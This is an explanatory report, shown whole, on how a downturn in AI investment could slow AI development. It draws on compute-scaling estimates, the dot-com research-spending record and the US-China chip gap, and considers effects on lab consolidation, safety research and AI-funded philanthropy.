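| Growth in a lab's research compute | Time horizon doubles every | Time to go from one-day to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year (the 2019–2025 pace) | 7 months | 2.6 years |
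| 2.5-fold | 9 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.8-fold (chip sales stop growing) | 14 months | 5.2 years |
| 1.4-fold (chip sales halve) | 25 months | 9.0 years |

These figures overstate the slowdown for any lab that increases its share of the world's chips. They also depend on a pattern from years when compute, staff and investment all grew together, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from compute. When Whitfill and colleagues accounted for the work of human researchers, halving compute growth still slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45%, compared with 50% otherwise.

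AI development has not visibly slowed so far. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But that is little evidence about whether less money would slow development, because the leading labs' own compute was still growing three- or fourfold a year.

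### Whether better algorithms or AI researchers could make up for it

Many AI researchers would object that software is improving faster than hardware. Labs need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the reduction at around tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. If that continued while the supply of chips stood still, AI would keep improving quickly.

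But some of that improvement may depend on training larger models. The article describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In a small training run, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM for the same result. In a run 30 times larger, it needed 26 times less. If most software gains are like this, a lab that can't afford bigger runs will miss many of them.

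Better training data, which depends less on scale, also explains part of the progress. The article attributes the previous year's gains in capabilities more to data than to training compute, which had not grown much. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation helps companies that are catching up more than it helps the leaders, since somebody has to train the large model first.

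AI systems are also starting to do AI research. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. Whitfill and colleagues leave out the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-run research speeds up progress without more hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the need for compute-heavy experiments as one of the strongest objections. Agents that write code for experiments don't help much if there are too few chips to run them, and the agents need chips too.

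The best direct evidence on whether researchers can replace compute is ambiguous. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from 2014 to 2024 on only four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). In one version of their analysis, labs could easily substitute research labor for compute. In a second version, which accounted for how large the leading models had become, they could hardly do so.

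*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, simulates a lab that loses nine-tenths of its research compute when AI is running most of the research. In the simulation, progress becomes about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to eight times. A crash is unlikely to cut a leading lab's compute that much. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, halving the compute would make progress about 1.7 times slower.

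Larsen and Dean expect a much shorter delay than Whitfill and colleagues do, largely because they think AI will soon take over AI research. They propose that labs deliberately limit capabilities research to 15% of their compute from January 2027, and estimate that this would postpone an intelligence explosion by about a year. At the lab in their example, the limit would cut compute for that research by about three-quarters, far more than most crashes would. A long crash could therefore delay AI development by several years or perhaps only one, depending on how soon AI takes over AI research.

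### Research spending after the dot-com crash

The closest historical evidence comes from the 1990s. *Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) estimated how each listed American high-tech company's research spending responded when its cash flow or income from share sales changed. Companies rarely borrow for research, because lenders can't recover their money from a failed experiment, so they rely on profits and on selling shares.

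Young companies spent much more on research when they had more cash or sold more shares, but mature companies did not. Mature companies in the same industries had similar technical opportunities, which suggests that the money itself led young companies to spend more. The effects were large enough that easier financing could explain most of the 1990s boom in research spending. Other studies of the link between finance and research have had mixed results, though many looked only at companies' internal cash.

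Research paid for by American industry rose from about 1.4% of GDP in 1994 to more than 1.8% in 2000, then slipped to around 1.7% over the next few years, according to the National Science Foundation. In dollars, it was roughly flat between 2000 and 2003. So the dot-com crash stopped the growth in research spending but didn't reverse most of it. Spending held up partly because research budgets go mostly to the salaries of people companies don't want to lose.

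The chip industry had a worse slump and still kept improving its products. Worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, from roughly $204 billion to $139 billion. Manufacturers introduced a new generation of smaller circuits that year and another by 2004. Intel, which had plenty of cash, raised its capital spending in 2001 to about $7.3 billion.

If the same pattern held for AI, a crash would cut research at OpenAI, which depends on selling shares, much more than at Google DeepMind. But flat spending would slow AI more than it slowed research in 2001, because labs have relied on using several times as much compute each year. If spending stayed flat, their compute would grow only as chips became cheaper and better.

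### Who would gain ground

Companies with cash would gain first, because chips, data centers and researchers would all become cheaper and fewer rivals would be bidding for them. Google is especially well placed because it designs its own chips and so avoids paying much of Nvidia's profit margin. Anthropic would also be among the stronger companies after its listing, as long as its sales stayed high enough to meet its very large commitments to cloud companies.

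Chinese developers might catch up if the American leaders slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity skills. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If the leaders progressed at half their present speed while Z.ai kept its current pace, the gap would close in 12 to 14 months.

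Z.ai may not be able to keep up its pace, though, because American export controls on chips limit Chinese labs more than a lack of money does. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. China is also more exposed than the US to disruptions in chip supply, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If Chinese labs train their models partly on the answers of American models, slower progress in the US would eventually slow them too.

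A crash could lead Washington to loosen its limits on chip sales to China, because Nvidia would have more reason to lobby for this if American orders fell. But Congress would find it hard to agree because of the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and suspected links to Chinese intelligence.

State-backed projects don't depend on share prices, so they could continue while private companies cut back. Gulf governments have money from oil, which the war with Iran has kept expensive, and they already invest in American labs. But no government has spent close to the roughly $730 billion that the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, and a recession would squeeze most public budgets. There is no good estimate of how much of the lost private money governments would replace.

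### Consolidation or a general slowdown

When strong labs buy the chips of failed ones, total compute stays the same but fewer labs hold it, which could speed up the leaders for a while. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a lab that doubled its research compute by absorbing an equal rival would eventually reach a time horizon almost twice as long as it otherwise would, a gain equal to about seven months of progress at the 2019–2025 pace. The merged lab would also stop duplicating experiments the two labs had run separately.

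But it would get this gain only once. After that, its progress would again depend on how fast its compute grew, and few companies can pay for rapid growth out of profits for long. Alphabet's operations bring in about $170 billion a year. The European Central Bank cites forecasts that America's biggest technology companies could spend $5.5 trillion by 2030, according to Croucher, and much of that money would have to come from lenders and shareholders. If they refused to provide it for several years, even the surviving companies would have to slow down.

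A fall in AI shares lasting about a year would probably lead mainly to consolidation, because the chips already on order would keep arriving and the richest companies could keep buying more. A slump of three years or more, with hyperscalers cutting their budgets, would probably slow the whole field from about 2028 or 2029. Rapidly automating research could shorten that slowdown, but companies would still need chips to run the automated researchers.

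### Safety work

A downturn could make AI development safer by slowing it, since labs would have more time to test each model and governments more time to write rules. With fewer labs competing, it would also be easier for them to agree on limits. Larsen and Dean want labs to slow down on purpose, with outside auditors checking how they use their compute. They think a year's delay would most likely not be enough by itself, and that governments should use it to set up something more lasting. If a crash caused the delay, no such plan would be in place, and a lab couldn't be sure that its rivals had slowed too.

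Lack of money could also push labs to release products sooner and test them less. There is little direct evidence for this, but OpenAI's record is discouraging. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a team working on how to control highly capable AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and former employees told Fortune that the team had never received close to that amount. This happened while money was easy to raise, so product work can crowd out safety research even without a crash. Nobody seems to have measured whether tighter budgets make the problem worse.

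Cutting safety research would save a lab very little. In Larsen and Dean's example, all research unrelated to capabilities uses 4% of the lab's compute. But safety research brings in no sales, so few people defend it when managers look for savings. Checks for misuse are probably less likely to be cut, because business customers and regulators expect them. Outside the labs, a crash could help safety researchers, since cheaper chips and laid-off engineers would let universities and small nonprofits do work they can't afford now.

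Those nonprofits depend on charitable gifts, many of which come from AI fortunes. The Next Web points out that gifts from founders, employees and company budgets all come from the same handful of companies. Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits. All of its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is presumably in Anthropic shares. If the share price halved, any shares set aside for charity would lose half their value, and labs might be cutting their own safety work at the same time.

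Charities would not have to return gifts already made from honestly earned shares, even if the whole AI industry failed. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* contrasts these gifts with grants from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 amid fraud. Charities that had received FTX money faced demands to return it, and others lost grants they had been promised.

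Future gifts are less certain. Anthropic's founders and employees probably can't sell their shares until about May 2027. A crash before then would shrink their gifts, and nonprofits that had hired staff in expectation of the money would have to find other funding or lay people off.
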